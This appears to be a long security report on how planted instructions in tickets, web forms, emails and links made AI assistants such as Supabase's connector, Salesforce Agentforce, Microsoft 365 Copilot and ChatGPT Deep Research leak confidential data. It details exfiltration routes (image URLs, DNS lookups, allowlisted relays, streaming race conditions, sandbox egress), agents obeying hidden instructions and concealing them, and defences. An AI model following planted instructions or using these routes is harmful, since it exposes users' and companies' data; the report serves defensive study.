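A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, proposed that each time an assistant reads someone's text, it should keep only the permissions it shares with that person. The assistant would lose access to the tokens as soon as it read the ticket. The commenter expected this to be very hard to get right, partly because the system has to track where each piece of text came from.

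In August 2026, Supabase (2026) introduced a company-wide login for using the connector with Claude. With this login, the connector runs every query with the employee's existing permissions, so a junior employee's assistant no longer depends on access that the organization's owner approved. However, a developer with broad rights still passes them on to the assistant, and an attacker can misuse them by planting an instruction.

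### Allowlists, row limits and templates

A parser breaks a query into its parts, so software can compare the command, tables and columns with an allowlist. For a request about support tickets, the list could include the ticket tables and leave out the tokens. This check would then have blocked the assistant's query for the tokens, whatever instructions the ticket contained.

Searching the query for forbidden words is less reliable. For example, a query for every column in the staff table returns salaries without containing the word "salary". A parser can also miss a forbidden table behind a view, which is a saved query that looks like a table. The software therefore has to look up what each view reads, and the database's permissions should also restrict the forbidden tables and columns in case the parser makes a mistake.

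Row limits would have done little here, because a table of access tokens may have only a few rows and a single token can be enough for an attacker. Limits are more useful for slowing the theft of a large customer table, provided they apply to the user's total as well as to each query. They should also cap the amount of text returned, because SQL can combine a whole column into a single cell. LangChain's standard prompt instructed the model to limit the number of rows, but a limit is a control only if a server enforces it.

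Fixed query templates are stricter. A developer writes each query in advance, with blanks for values such as a ticket number, and the model can only choose a template and fill in the blanks. A template for listing recent tickets can't return tokens. An attacker could still combine permitted templates, for instance by having the model look up another customer's phone number and post it as a reply to the ticket.

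This approach reduces flexibility. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), which proposes controlling how data moves between a database and an agent, notes that developers must predict all the data future tasks will need. That may be feasible for an assistant that answers a few dozen questions about leave, but it is much less practical for a developer investigating an unfamiliar fault, the kind of user Supabase's connector was built for.

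### Warnings and human approval

Supabase's early countermeasures included wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions in the data. In July 2025 a Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News that the published attacks had stopped working after this and other changes, even with less capable models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

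Repeating known attacks reveals little about new ones. The engineer called the changes mitigations. By September, Supabase had concluded that the warnings and its experiments with classifiers reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) shows how often attacks can succeed when the model is the main safeguard. It tested four models with 500 attacks each in two types of agent. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79% against agents that first wrote a plan. One of the models was DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and the newest Claude models have done far better in other tests. The more capable models in the study tended to be easier to manipulate because they followed complex instructions better.

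Human approval could have stopped the Supabase demonstration twice, when the assistant asked to read the tokens and when it asked to write to the ticket. A developer who had only asked for a list of tickets would have had reason to refuse both. Supabase recommends approving each tool call by hand but warns that users get tired of doing so.

The person also has to see the query. In the support thread *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, Cursor acknowledges that an update had removed the SQL from its approval prompt, so developers could read a query only after it had run. Willison's database assistant, described in *datasette-agent 0.3a0* (Willison, 2026), displays the proposed command before writing anything and applies the user's permissions.

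Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a later copy of the connector's documentation, describes another confirmation prompt for SQL that the server classifies as destructive. This prompt might not have appeared in the demonstration, because adding a message to a ticket deletes nothing. Some applications also answer such prompts automatically.

In April 2026, Supabase added a notice about row-level security to the list of tables that the assistant receives, according to NewReleases' *mcp-server-supabase* (2026). The notice may prompt a developer to add missing rules, but it does not restrict an account that is exempt from row-level security.

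The surest protection was to connect a test database instead of real records, so that the outsider would have received only fake tokens. Supabase (2025) repeated its advice never to connect production data (the live records of a working service) when it began hosting the connector itself that October. The later documentation allows a connection to production when the task requires it, with read-only mode and the narrowest query that will answer the question. Supabase had already acknowledged in September that many people building software with AI work directly on their production databases.

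### Permitted answers that reveal a secret

All the checks described so far examine one query at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that several legitimate queries can together reveal something that none of them returns alone. An assistant makes this kind of leak easier because it can plan a series of queries and combine the results itself. The researchers tested 14 attack techniques on six database assistants, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery, and found substantial vulnerabilities.

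Suppose the HR assistant may report average salaries but not individual ones. An employee asks for the average in a team of ten and gets £50,000. She then asks for the average without the manager and gets £48,000. The ten salaries add up to £500,000 and the other nine to £432,000, so the manager earns £68,000. In general, if *A* is the average of *n* salaries and *B* the average without one of them, the missing salary is

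*nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*

Both queries would pass the checks described above because they change nothing, use a permitted calculation and return one number each. Rounding the averages to the nearest £100 barely helps, because the employee still learns that the manager earns between £67,050 and £68,950.

A common countermeasure is a minimum group size. If the assistant refuses to give averages for fewer than five people, it blocks the most obvious question, but it still answers for a group of ten and for nine of the same people, which reveals the tenth person's value. It could also refuse to answer for both of two groups that differ by fewer than five people, but somebody can sometimes get around this rule by combining three answers.

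For example, suppose the London office and the finance team have 11 members each and share one member. The employee asks for the average salary in London, the average in finance and the average for the 21 people in either group. Adding the salary totals for London and finance counts the shared member twice, so subtracting the total for all 21 leaves that person's salary. Each pair of groups differs by at least ten people, so a rule that compares only pairs would allow all three questions.

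Software can prevent this by recording which groups it has reported on and refusing to give any average that would let someone calculate an individual salary. If the decision depends only on who is in each group, a refusal reveals nothing about anyone's pay. But honest users get more refusals as the record grows, and the software can't account for what users learn elsewhere. For example, nine members of a ten-person team who compare payslips can work out the tenth salary from the team average.

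A query budget limits how many statistics each user can request. It slows down anyone trying to reconstruct a whole payroll, but two questions were enough to find the manager's salary, and a budget small enough to prevent that would make the assistant almost useless for analysis. Colleagues can also pool their answers. Even asking for the team's average pay just twice, before and after somebody joins, can reveal the newcomer's pay.

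Adding random noise to the answers gives a more general form of protection. Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. If salaries range from zero to *M* and the membership of a group of *n* people is public, a standard method adds noise with an average size of

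*M*/(*nε*)

With a maximum salary of £100,000 and an *ε* of 1, the average error is £10,000 for a team of ten and £100 for a department of 1,000. Calculating the manager's salary from the two team averages multiplies the errors along with the averages, so the result is off by about £150,000 on average.

The privacy loss adds up with every answer, so this method also needs a budget. Otherwise, a user could repeat a question and average away the noise. The main drawback is that answers about small groups are inaccurate. Raising *ε* to 10 cuts the average error for the team of ten to £1,000, but one person's salary can then change the probability of an answer by a factor of about 22,000, which leaves almost no privacy guarantee.

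## A customer database fed by public forms: Salesforce Agentforce

In the Supabase demonstration, the outsider could read the stolen tokens because the assistant posted them to the outsider's own support ticket. Someone who fills in a sales form on a company's website usually can't see the company's records, so an attacker who starts there needs another way to get the data out. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, restricts the web addresses that its AI agents can include in replies. Security researchers got data past its controls in 2025, and past a stricter version in 2026.

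### From a web form to a customer record

Customer relationship management (CRM) software stores records of a company's customers, contacts and deals. Salesforce's Agentforce adds AI agents that read these records, draft messages and take actions. Another Salesforce feature, Web-to-Lead, creates forms for a company's public website, such as a form for conference attendees. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, Salesforce saves each entry in the CRM system as a lead, the record of a possible customer.

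A public form has to accept text from strangers. The company can restrict the phone number field to digits, but a comments field has to accept ordinary sentences, and an instruction to an AI agent can be an ordinary sentence. When a salesperson later asks Agentforce about the lead, the agent reads the comment along with the request. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the planted text stays in the database, so each new request about the same lead gives it another chance to work.

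The possible damage depends on what the agent can query. The security company Zenity, in a report quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, says the query tool of one standard Salesforce agent can typically reach accounts, contacts and more. Summarizing one lead requires far less access, so narrower permissions would help here, as they would have with Supabase.

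Zenity had already attacked Salesforce's Einstein assistant this way in August 2025, using its own example of a public support-case form. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how a sales representative's routine question about the latest cases triggered the planted text, which caused the assistant to reroute customer contacts through the attacker's domains. Such an attack doesn't need a link in the reply, because employees may themselves send confidential messages to the attacker once an agent has changed a customer's email address.

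### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma Security, which sells a security platform for AI agents, reported a flaw in Agentforce to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

Noma submitted a lead that mixed harmless questions with a request for other leads' email addresses. Noma also instructed the agent to end its reply with an image whose URL contained those addresses, so displaying the reply to an employee would send the addresses to the image's server.

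Salesforce had a content security policy that should have prevented this by letting the browser load images only from approved sites. But as Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*, the registration of one approved domain had expired, which allowed somebody else to register it. Noma bought the domain for $5, according to *Prompt injection* (2025), a news report from The Register. Noma then set up a server to record incoming requests, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

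The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy listed a domain by name, with no check on who owned it. Noma warned that an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control." The expiry is easy to overlook because an unused domain can lapse without breaking anything in the product.

The risk grows with the length of the list. Suppose a company approves 40 outside domains, and each has a 1% chance per year of expiring unnoticed. The chance that at least one expires unnoticed within a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. Regularly checking renewal dates and owners and deleting entries the company no longer needs would both reduce this risk.

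### Replacing untrusted links

Salesforce regained control of the domain and added a second safeguard. Since 8 September 2025, an administrator has had to approve every outside address that an agent generates or calls, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports. Approved addresses go on a list called Trusted URLs. Salesforce allows its own standard addresses by default.

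PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software replaces any address that isn't on the list with the marker URL_REDACTED before an agent's reply appears in the Salesforce web application. If a reply contains a link to the company's help site, which is on the list, and an image from an unknown server, the employee sees the link and, instead of the image, the marker. The browser never receives the image's address, so it can't send a request there.

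Redaction covers more than the content security policy, which limits what the browser loads by itself but doesn't stop an employee from clicking a link to a fake login page. Redaction removes that link. According to PromptArmor, it also removes addresses from HTML and CSS, the code that sets a page's structure and appearance, so an attacker can't use them to load a fake login screen over the chat.

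Like other checks on outbound requests, redaction doesn't depend on detecting the injection, because an attacker can't get a server onto the approved list by rewording an instruction. It removes a large class of leaks, those through an image or link in a chat reply, and comparing an address with a list takes very little computation.

The change removes some useful links. TechNadu warns that it could disrupt agents that link to outside documentation or feedback forms until an administrator approves those sites. Each approval also adds a possible route for data to leak. For example, Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives Google's documents site as an example of an address to add, but that site also hosts Google Forms, through which Superhuman could leak emails.

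An administrator can limit this risk by approving an address for links but not for images. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs* describes separate controls for each type of content that pages may load from an address. PromptArmor recommends blocking images unless the company needs them. It also warns against wildcard entries such as `*.example.com`, which approve every site under a domain, when strangers can publish on some of those sites. According to TechNadu, an approved address is valid throughout the company's Salesforce system, so the agents may also be able to use an address that somebody approved for another purpose.

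Some products make redaction optional. Glean, which sells a workplace assistant, lets administrators either redact untrusted links or flag them for review and leave the reply unchanged. Flagging leaves a record for investigators, but it can't stop a leak through an image, because the browser fetches the image before anyone reviews the reply.

### SalesBleed

On 24 September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak, Zenity published a set of flaws it called SalesBleed. As in ForcedLeak, the instructions were planted through a Web-to-Lead form. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent queried other records and sent out company names and deal sizes without the employee clicking anything.

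Antipov reports that the link check mishandled some domain endings and some sequences of special characters, so it let through addresses that a browser could still use. Such gaps are hard to rule out because the filter has to recognize everything that a browser will treat as a link. There are more than a thousand domain endings, and browsers accept many irregular ways of writing an address.

Building the displayed reply from scratch is safer. The software splits the model's text into parts, keeps only the formatting it recognizes, and writes out each approved link itself. Anything else appears as plain text. This works only if the program that receives the reply leaves plain text alone, but many chat and email programs turn anything that resembles an address into a link.

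According to Antipov, the request could also leave before Agentforce displayed a notice that security policies had blocked the content. An address takes up only one line of a reply, so the check has to finish before the browser receives that line.

Antipov describes a browser requesting an image from the attacker's server, while Poireault writes that the data left through the domain name system (DNS). The two descriptions are compatible, because a browser normally has to look up a server's name in DNS before it can request an image from it.

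### Why a lookup can carry data

Computers on the internet find each other by number, so before a browser can contact `example.com`, it has to look up that name's number. It sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by the company or its internet provider. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries other servers until it reaches a name server chosen by the domain's owner.

A domain's owner can put almost any text in front of the domain name. Suppose an attacker owns `attacker.example`, and an agent's reply contains an image URL with the host name `daniel-52000.attacker.example`. The resolver has never handled that name before, so it queries the attacker's name server for the IP address. The query contains Daniel's salary, so the attacker gets it even if the server replies that the name doesn't exist and the browser loads nothing.

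One DNS lookup can carry about 150 bytes, or six email addresses of 25 characters each. A full domain name has at most 253 characters, including the dots and the attacker's own domain. A standard host name uses only 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen, and case doesn't matter, so each character can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 37, or about 5.2 bits. Stealing 10,000 such addresses would take nearly 1,700 lookups, which a company might notice in its network logs, but a password or the size of a deal fits into a single lookup.

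A firewall that blocks connections to unknown websites may not help, because the name lookup comes before the connection. The company can have its own resolver refuse names outside an approved list instead of forwarding the queries, but the list would be hard to maintain for staff who browse the whole web, and it wouldn't cover an employee whose laptop uses a different resolver at home. Browsers may also look up the names in a page's links before anyone clicks them, so a rule that covers only loaded images and pages can miss some lookups.

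### Replies that go to Slack or email

SalesBleed's second route was through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. When a link appears in a Slack message, Slack fetches information from the linked address to create a preview. Zenity used this to send out data as soon as an agent's message appeared. The Salesforce page's content security policy had no effect because the request came from Slack.

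Agents could also reply in Slack conversations without a user's approval, and their replies didn't clearly show who had triggered them. An outsider could have used a planted lead to send staff a phishing message, meant to trick them into giving up passwords or other information. Staff might have trusted the message because it came from their own company's agent.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the link check on 18 August, and 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, writes that the fix was confirmed on 19 August. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now identified the person behind them, and on 21 September that posting to Slack now required the user's approval.

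Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* reports that agents built by customers could still leak data by email after the 2025 fix, because Trusted URLs restricts only the URLs in displayed output. An email can carry the stolen data in its text, with no link for a filter to remove. The agent can send the email on its own unless the customer has turned on approval for that action.

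Masking replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the model reads the record, so it works whichever route the data takes. PromptArmor recommends it and lists ten types of data that Salesforce can find by pattern, including names, email addresses and company names. Deal sizes are not among them, so a company would have to mask those by selecting the database field. If the software later puts the real values back into the reply, it must not do so inside web addresses. Otherwise a planted instruction could make the model put a placeholder in an address, and the software would replace it with the real data.

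### Whether anyone stole data

No one has publicly tied either flaw to a real theft. 三村 found no reports that anyone had abused SalesBleed and no entry for it in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. In a statement quoted in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the company acknowledged Noma's report and said it had released patches.

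OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) describes another Agentforce flaw that could be exploited through public forms, found by the firm Capsule Security. The entry's explanation states that attackers exploited the flaws in practice, but its AI-generated summary reports only that researchers discovered them and that patches followed. The explanation may therefore describe a demonstration as a theft.

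Noma and Zenity both sell products that protect AI agents, and Noma had recently raised $100 million when it published ForcedLeak. Both benefit when companies worry about such flaws, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the urgency. That incentive is a weaker reason to doubt that ForcedLeak existed, since Salesforce acknowledged the report and changed its product.

The lack of reported thefts is only modestly reassuring, because a company that doesn't log its domain-name lookups may be unable to tell whether data left through them. It can still search for the planted text, which remains in the customer database unless somebody deletes it. Hackread reports that Noma advised Salesforce customers to check all their existing leads for unusual submissions.

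## Search across company mail and files: Microsoft 365 Copilot

The attacks on Salesforce's agents started with a public web form. Email is even more open to outsiders, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send a message. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, calendar entries and files that the employee has permission to read. Some of those emails come from strangers, so Copilot may retrieve a stranger's message together with confidential documents.

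Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of flaws in Copilot, called EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Each let an outsider's instructions make Copilot send an employee's data to an outside server. Microsoft has fixed them all, and nobody has reported a real theft.

### The layers of defence

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that Copilot had in early 2025. A classifier checked incoming text for cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies. A content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from sites that Microsoft had not approved.

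None of these layers limited what Copilot could read. If an employee asked about the annual pay review, Copilot could put the HR department's draft and a stranger's email about pay into the same input, because the employee was allowed to open both.

Several layers of defence can be weaker than they look if an attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt. Suppose each of three layers stops nine attacks in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but an attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs about ten tries per layer on average, or about 30 in total. Anyone with their own Copilot account can practise this way.

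Aim Labs, the research team that found EchoLeak, seems to have worked in much this way. In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, the team first got past the classifier and the link filter, then looked for a way to send the data without a click, and after that studied which sites the browser policy allowed.

### EchoLeak: an unopened email

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack began with an email whose instructions were worded as an ordinary request to the employee receiving it, so the classifier did not flag them. The employee did not have to open the email. Copilot retrieved it later, while answering a question about something else, and followed the instructions.

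Copilot then put confidential details into a web address in its reply. The link filter should have removed that address, but it recognized only one way of writing a link. Copilot formats its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which has two common ways of linking to a page:

- The address can follow the linked words directly, as in `[leave policy](hr.example/leave)`.
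- A label can follow the linked words, as in `[leave policy][hr]`, with the address on a separate line elsewhere in the text.

Both produce the same link on the screen, but the filter removed only the first kind. At this stage, the employee still had to click the link for the data to leave. However, Markdown images can also be written both ways, and a browser requests an image without a click.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. The new part was the series of ways it got around Microsoft's safeguards. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

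Adding the second notation to the filter would close this gap but leave others. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a different Copilot feature that displayed web pages written by the model. The feature removed image tags from those pages but not style sheets, which control a page's appearance and can load background images. The researcher found this omission by asking Copilot to write a page with as many ways of loading an outside resource as possible.

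As with Agentforce, it is safer to check each address after parsing the reply and before rendering it, because parsing turns both notations into the same kind of link. The filter and the display must use the same parser, or an attacker can look for text that the two interpret differently.

### Approved sites that fetch other addresses

In EchoLeak, the content security policy would have blocked a direct request for the image from the attacker's server. But the policy allowed requests to the site that hosts a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches web addresses to prepare previews. The browser therefore sent Teams a request containing the attacker's address, and Teams fetched that address, which delivered the data.

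The browser followed the content security policy throughout, but such a policy only restricts which sites the browser itself contacts. It doesn't control what those sites do next. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce, an approved domain had expired and been bought by someone else. Here, Microsoft still owned the approved site, which was working as designed.

One such site can make the whole allowlist useless. Let *A* be the set of approved sites and *F*(*a*) the set of addresses that site *a* will fetch for anyone who asks. Data can then reach every address in

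*A* ∪ ⋃<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *F*(*a*)

If one approved site fetches any public address, this set is the entire public web. Removing other sites from the list doesn't shrink the set until that site is also removed or stops fetching.

One remedy is to delete the site from the policy, but the product may need it for pictures and previews. Another is to approve only one folder on the site, which helps if the fetching service is in a different folder. Reddy and Gujral suggest a third, a relay that fetches only signed addresses. The application checks an address and attaches a code that nobody else can compute, and the relay refuses any request without a valid, recent code. This works only if the application is selective, because if it signs every address the model writes, it will also sign the attacker's.

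A relay also makes theft harder to notice. The employee's browser contacts a Microsoft site, and Microsoft's servers then make the request to the attacker. The company's network logs would record the browser's contact with Microsoft, which is routine in any office that uses Microsoft's products.

Microsoft began fixing EchoLeak's flaws in the spring of 2025 and finished the fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the report. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips links of the second kind and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Stripping links from incoming email is only a partial defence, because an attacker can still instruct the model in plain words to write a link itself.

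### SearchLeak: a request sent before the cleaning

The security company Varonis published the next set of flaws on 15 June 2026. They affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that a link to the search page could contain a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. An employee who clicked an attacker's link therefore sent Copilot instructions written by the attacker.

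This attack needed a click, but the link led to a real Microsoft site, so software that blocks suspicious sites had no basis for blocking it. A classifier that looks for planted instructions in retrieved emails would probably have missed the attack, because the instruction arrived in place of the employee's question. Varonis had used the same trick against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Varonis disclosed Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

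Copilot Enterprise Search guarded against dangerous formatting in its replies by marking them as code, which makes a browser display an image tag as text instead of loading the image. The method was sound, but Copilot applied it only after it had finished writing the reply, when the browser was already displaying it. The times below are invented, but the order of events follows Varonis's description.

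| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Copilot starts writing, and the browser displays the text as it arrives |
| 2.0 s | The image's address is complete |
| 2.1 s | The browser starts to draw the image and sends a request for it |
| 2.3 s | The attacker's server receives the data |
| 8.0 s | Copilot finishes writing |
| 8.1 s | The cleaning step turns the image into plain text |

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. In this example, the cleaning step is about six seconds too late. Speeding it up would not help, because it cannot start until Copilot has finished, and the browser always loads the image before then. Afterwards the employee sees harmless text where the image had been.

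The remedy is to clean the reply before the browser displays any of it. Copilot could hold back the whole reply until it is clean, but the employee in this example would then wait eight seconds for the first word. Varonis instead recommends cleaning the text at the moment of display. The software checks each piece just before it appears on the page, while Copilot continues writing the rest.

A piece of text can end in the middle of a link, so the software has to hold the unfinished link back, or show it as plain text, until it has the full address. With Markdown's reference-style links, the address may not arrive until the end of the reply. The software can show the linked words immediately as plain text and turn them into a link after checking the address. Displaying an active link or image before the check and removing it later would bring back the original fault.

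A complete password fits into one image request, so a late classifier can't cut it short as it can a weapon recipe. Varonis' demonstration took only the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes, which are often valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web.

The request also had to get past the browser policy, which allowed every Bing address. Bing's search-by-image feature downloads a picture from whatever address the user supplies, so it passed on the stolen data just as Teams had in EchoLeak. Varonis advises companies to review their allowlists for any site that fetches content from addresses supplied by users.

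Microsoft's advisory of 4 June 2026, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, states that the company had already fully mitigated the flaw and that customers did not need to act, but it does not describe the fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that in August 2026 Varonis disclosed another set of Copilot flaws, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with entries planted in the assistant's memory, and that Microsoft patched these on its servers too.

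### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three more attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, each attack started with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and the injection classifier stopped none of them.

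The attacks differed in how they extracted data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the dates of the fixes.

| Route | What contacted the attacker's server | Why the browser policy did not help | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address in a reply | Bing | It covered only the browser's request to Microsoft | 15 November |
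| Link in a saved file | Microsoft's background processing of files | No browser took part | 11 November |
| Code sandbox | A program that Copilot wrote and ran | No browser took part | 17 September |

The image route resembled SearchLeak, except that the employee did not have to click anything. Antipov (2026) writes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on 4 June, so a similar route through Bing was still working, or working again, at most 11 weeks later. Microsoft may have closed only the route that Varonis reported, leaving Bing able to fetch addresses in other ways.

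In the second route, Copilot created a document containing a link with confidential data in it and saved the document to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. A request containing the data left Microsoft's servers one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the document. This happened with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) reports that the timing and technical details of the requests were consistent with automated link inspection.

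If that explanation is right, the data got out when a system that checks links for danger visited a link containing it. To catch this, software would have to inspect every file Copilot creates before saving it, and apply the same rules to links in the file as to links in the chat.

Willison (2026) described a related case in May, in an agent called Copilot Cowork. The agent could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval, and opening one could load images from outside sites. Those image requests could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files without a login.

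The third route used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers had a program send confidential data directly to an outside server.

Tamilselvan distinguishes a program's own connection settings, which the program may be able to change or ignore, from a network rule enforced outside the sandbox, which blocks the connection whatever the program does. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

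### Severity scores

Companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to deal with first. Microsoft and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave different scores to the same Copilot flaws.

| Flaw | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) | 8.6 | – |

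The two scores for SearchLeak differ because of the click. With the other answers that Microsoft and the NVD both gave, the scoring formula reduces to about

3.60 + 4.57*u*

rounded up to one decimal place. The value of *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not, which produces 6.5 and 7.5. As Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains, the NVD assumed that the attack needed no user action. Microsoft's lower score fits Varonis' account better, since the employee had to click a link. Microsoft nevertheless rated the flaw "Critical" on its own separate scale, although CVSS counts 6.5 as medium.

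In its record for EchoLeak, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft assumed that the harm extended beyond Copilot and that an attacker could also alter some data. The NVD assumed neither in its entry, which appears in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Antipov reports that the sandbox flaw's score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. For a flaw that exposes data beyond the faulty component, the scoring formula gives 7.4 if the victim must take an action and 8.6 if not, so the reviewers probably decided that no action was necessary. Public scores for the other two ReLeak flaws, CVE-2026-124115 and CVE-2026-124132, were not available in early December.

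These numbers don't measure how much data a company would lose, which depends mainly on what the targeted employee can read. The same flaw could expose a few lunch invitations in one mailbox and details of an unannounced takeover in another.

### Reports of misuse

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded EchoLeak's exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak lists "No" for exploitation. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak when it published its report.

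Microsoft's statements deserve some weight because it runs the services that relayed the data, and its logs could contain traces of a theft that a customer would never see. But Microsoft has not explained how it searched, and a stolen email title inside a request to Bing may look much like any other picture search. Cato's assurance is weaker evidence because an outside company can't inspect Microsoft's logs.

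### Whether the layers worked

This record can be read in Microsoft's favour. Researchers found the flaws before any known attacker did and reported them privately. Microsoft repaired them on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. By contrast, people were still downloading an unpatched version of the Anthropic database connector months after the fix. The layers of defence also made the attacks harder. EchoLeak needed a relay to get past the browser policy and an unusual notation to get past the link filter.

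Cato's researchers take a much less favourable view, writing a year after EchoLeak that "too little progress has been made." Copilot still followed instructions in a stranger's email, the classifier still missed them, and an approved Microsoft service still relayed the data. Copilot had also gained the ability to create files and run code, and both created new routes for exfiltration.

The Next Web was also critical in June, but it overstated the case. It counted "three disclosures in six months" and said each defeated the protections that the previous fix should have established. The three, EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak, became public over about a year. Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot, so it was hardly a test of the fixes to the business version.

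Cato and Varonis both sell security products and benefit from alarm about Copilot. A successful demonstration also shows little about how many attempts failed first. Cato used AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, so Copilot resisted some attempts. Its defences may have improved considerably in a year even though three attacks got through.

Even so, the evidence supports Cato on the main point. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, every layer in the attack's path failed, and the data was safe only because the people who got through were researchers. Private reporting and repair did more to protect the data than the layers did, and the repairs were not always quick. The image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it, and attackers, too, can use AI agents to search for such flaws.

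The browser policy and the link filter can only block routes that Microsoft has thought of. Reddy and Gujral propose a restriction that applies earlier, when Copilot decides what to read. Copilot would answer questions about internal matters from internal sources only, and would include outside emails only if the employee asked for them. EchoLeak would then have failed whatever the email said, and the ReLeak attacks probably would have too, as long as the question was about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not test the idea.

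The restriction would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its instruction came from a link, not an email. It would also prevent Copilot from giving employees some of the help they want. For example, a salesperson who asks whether a client's latest offer is above the company's minimum price needs an answer that uses both the client's email and a confidential price list.

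## Requests sent by the assistant's own tools: ChatGPT connectors and the Silent Egress experiment

In most of the Copilot attacks, the employee's browser made the first request, so a browser policy might have stopped it. Many assistants can also open web pages themselves. In that case the provider's servers send the request, and it bypasses both the employee's browser and the company's network. In 2025 researchers stole data this way from a mailbox connected to ChatGPT, and in 2026 a team at eBay measured how often such a theft leaves a trace in the assistant's reply.

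### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends five to 30 minutes searching the web and other sources, then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, file stores and other services. *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company Radware planted hidden instructions in an email to a user who had connected Gmail. The user later asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent found the employee's name and home address in a genuine HR message, read the planted email, added both details to a web address on Radware's server, and opened that address. It did not ask for confirmation, and the user saw no sign of the request.

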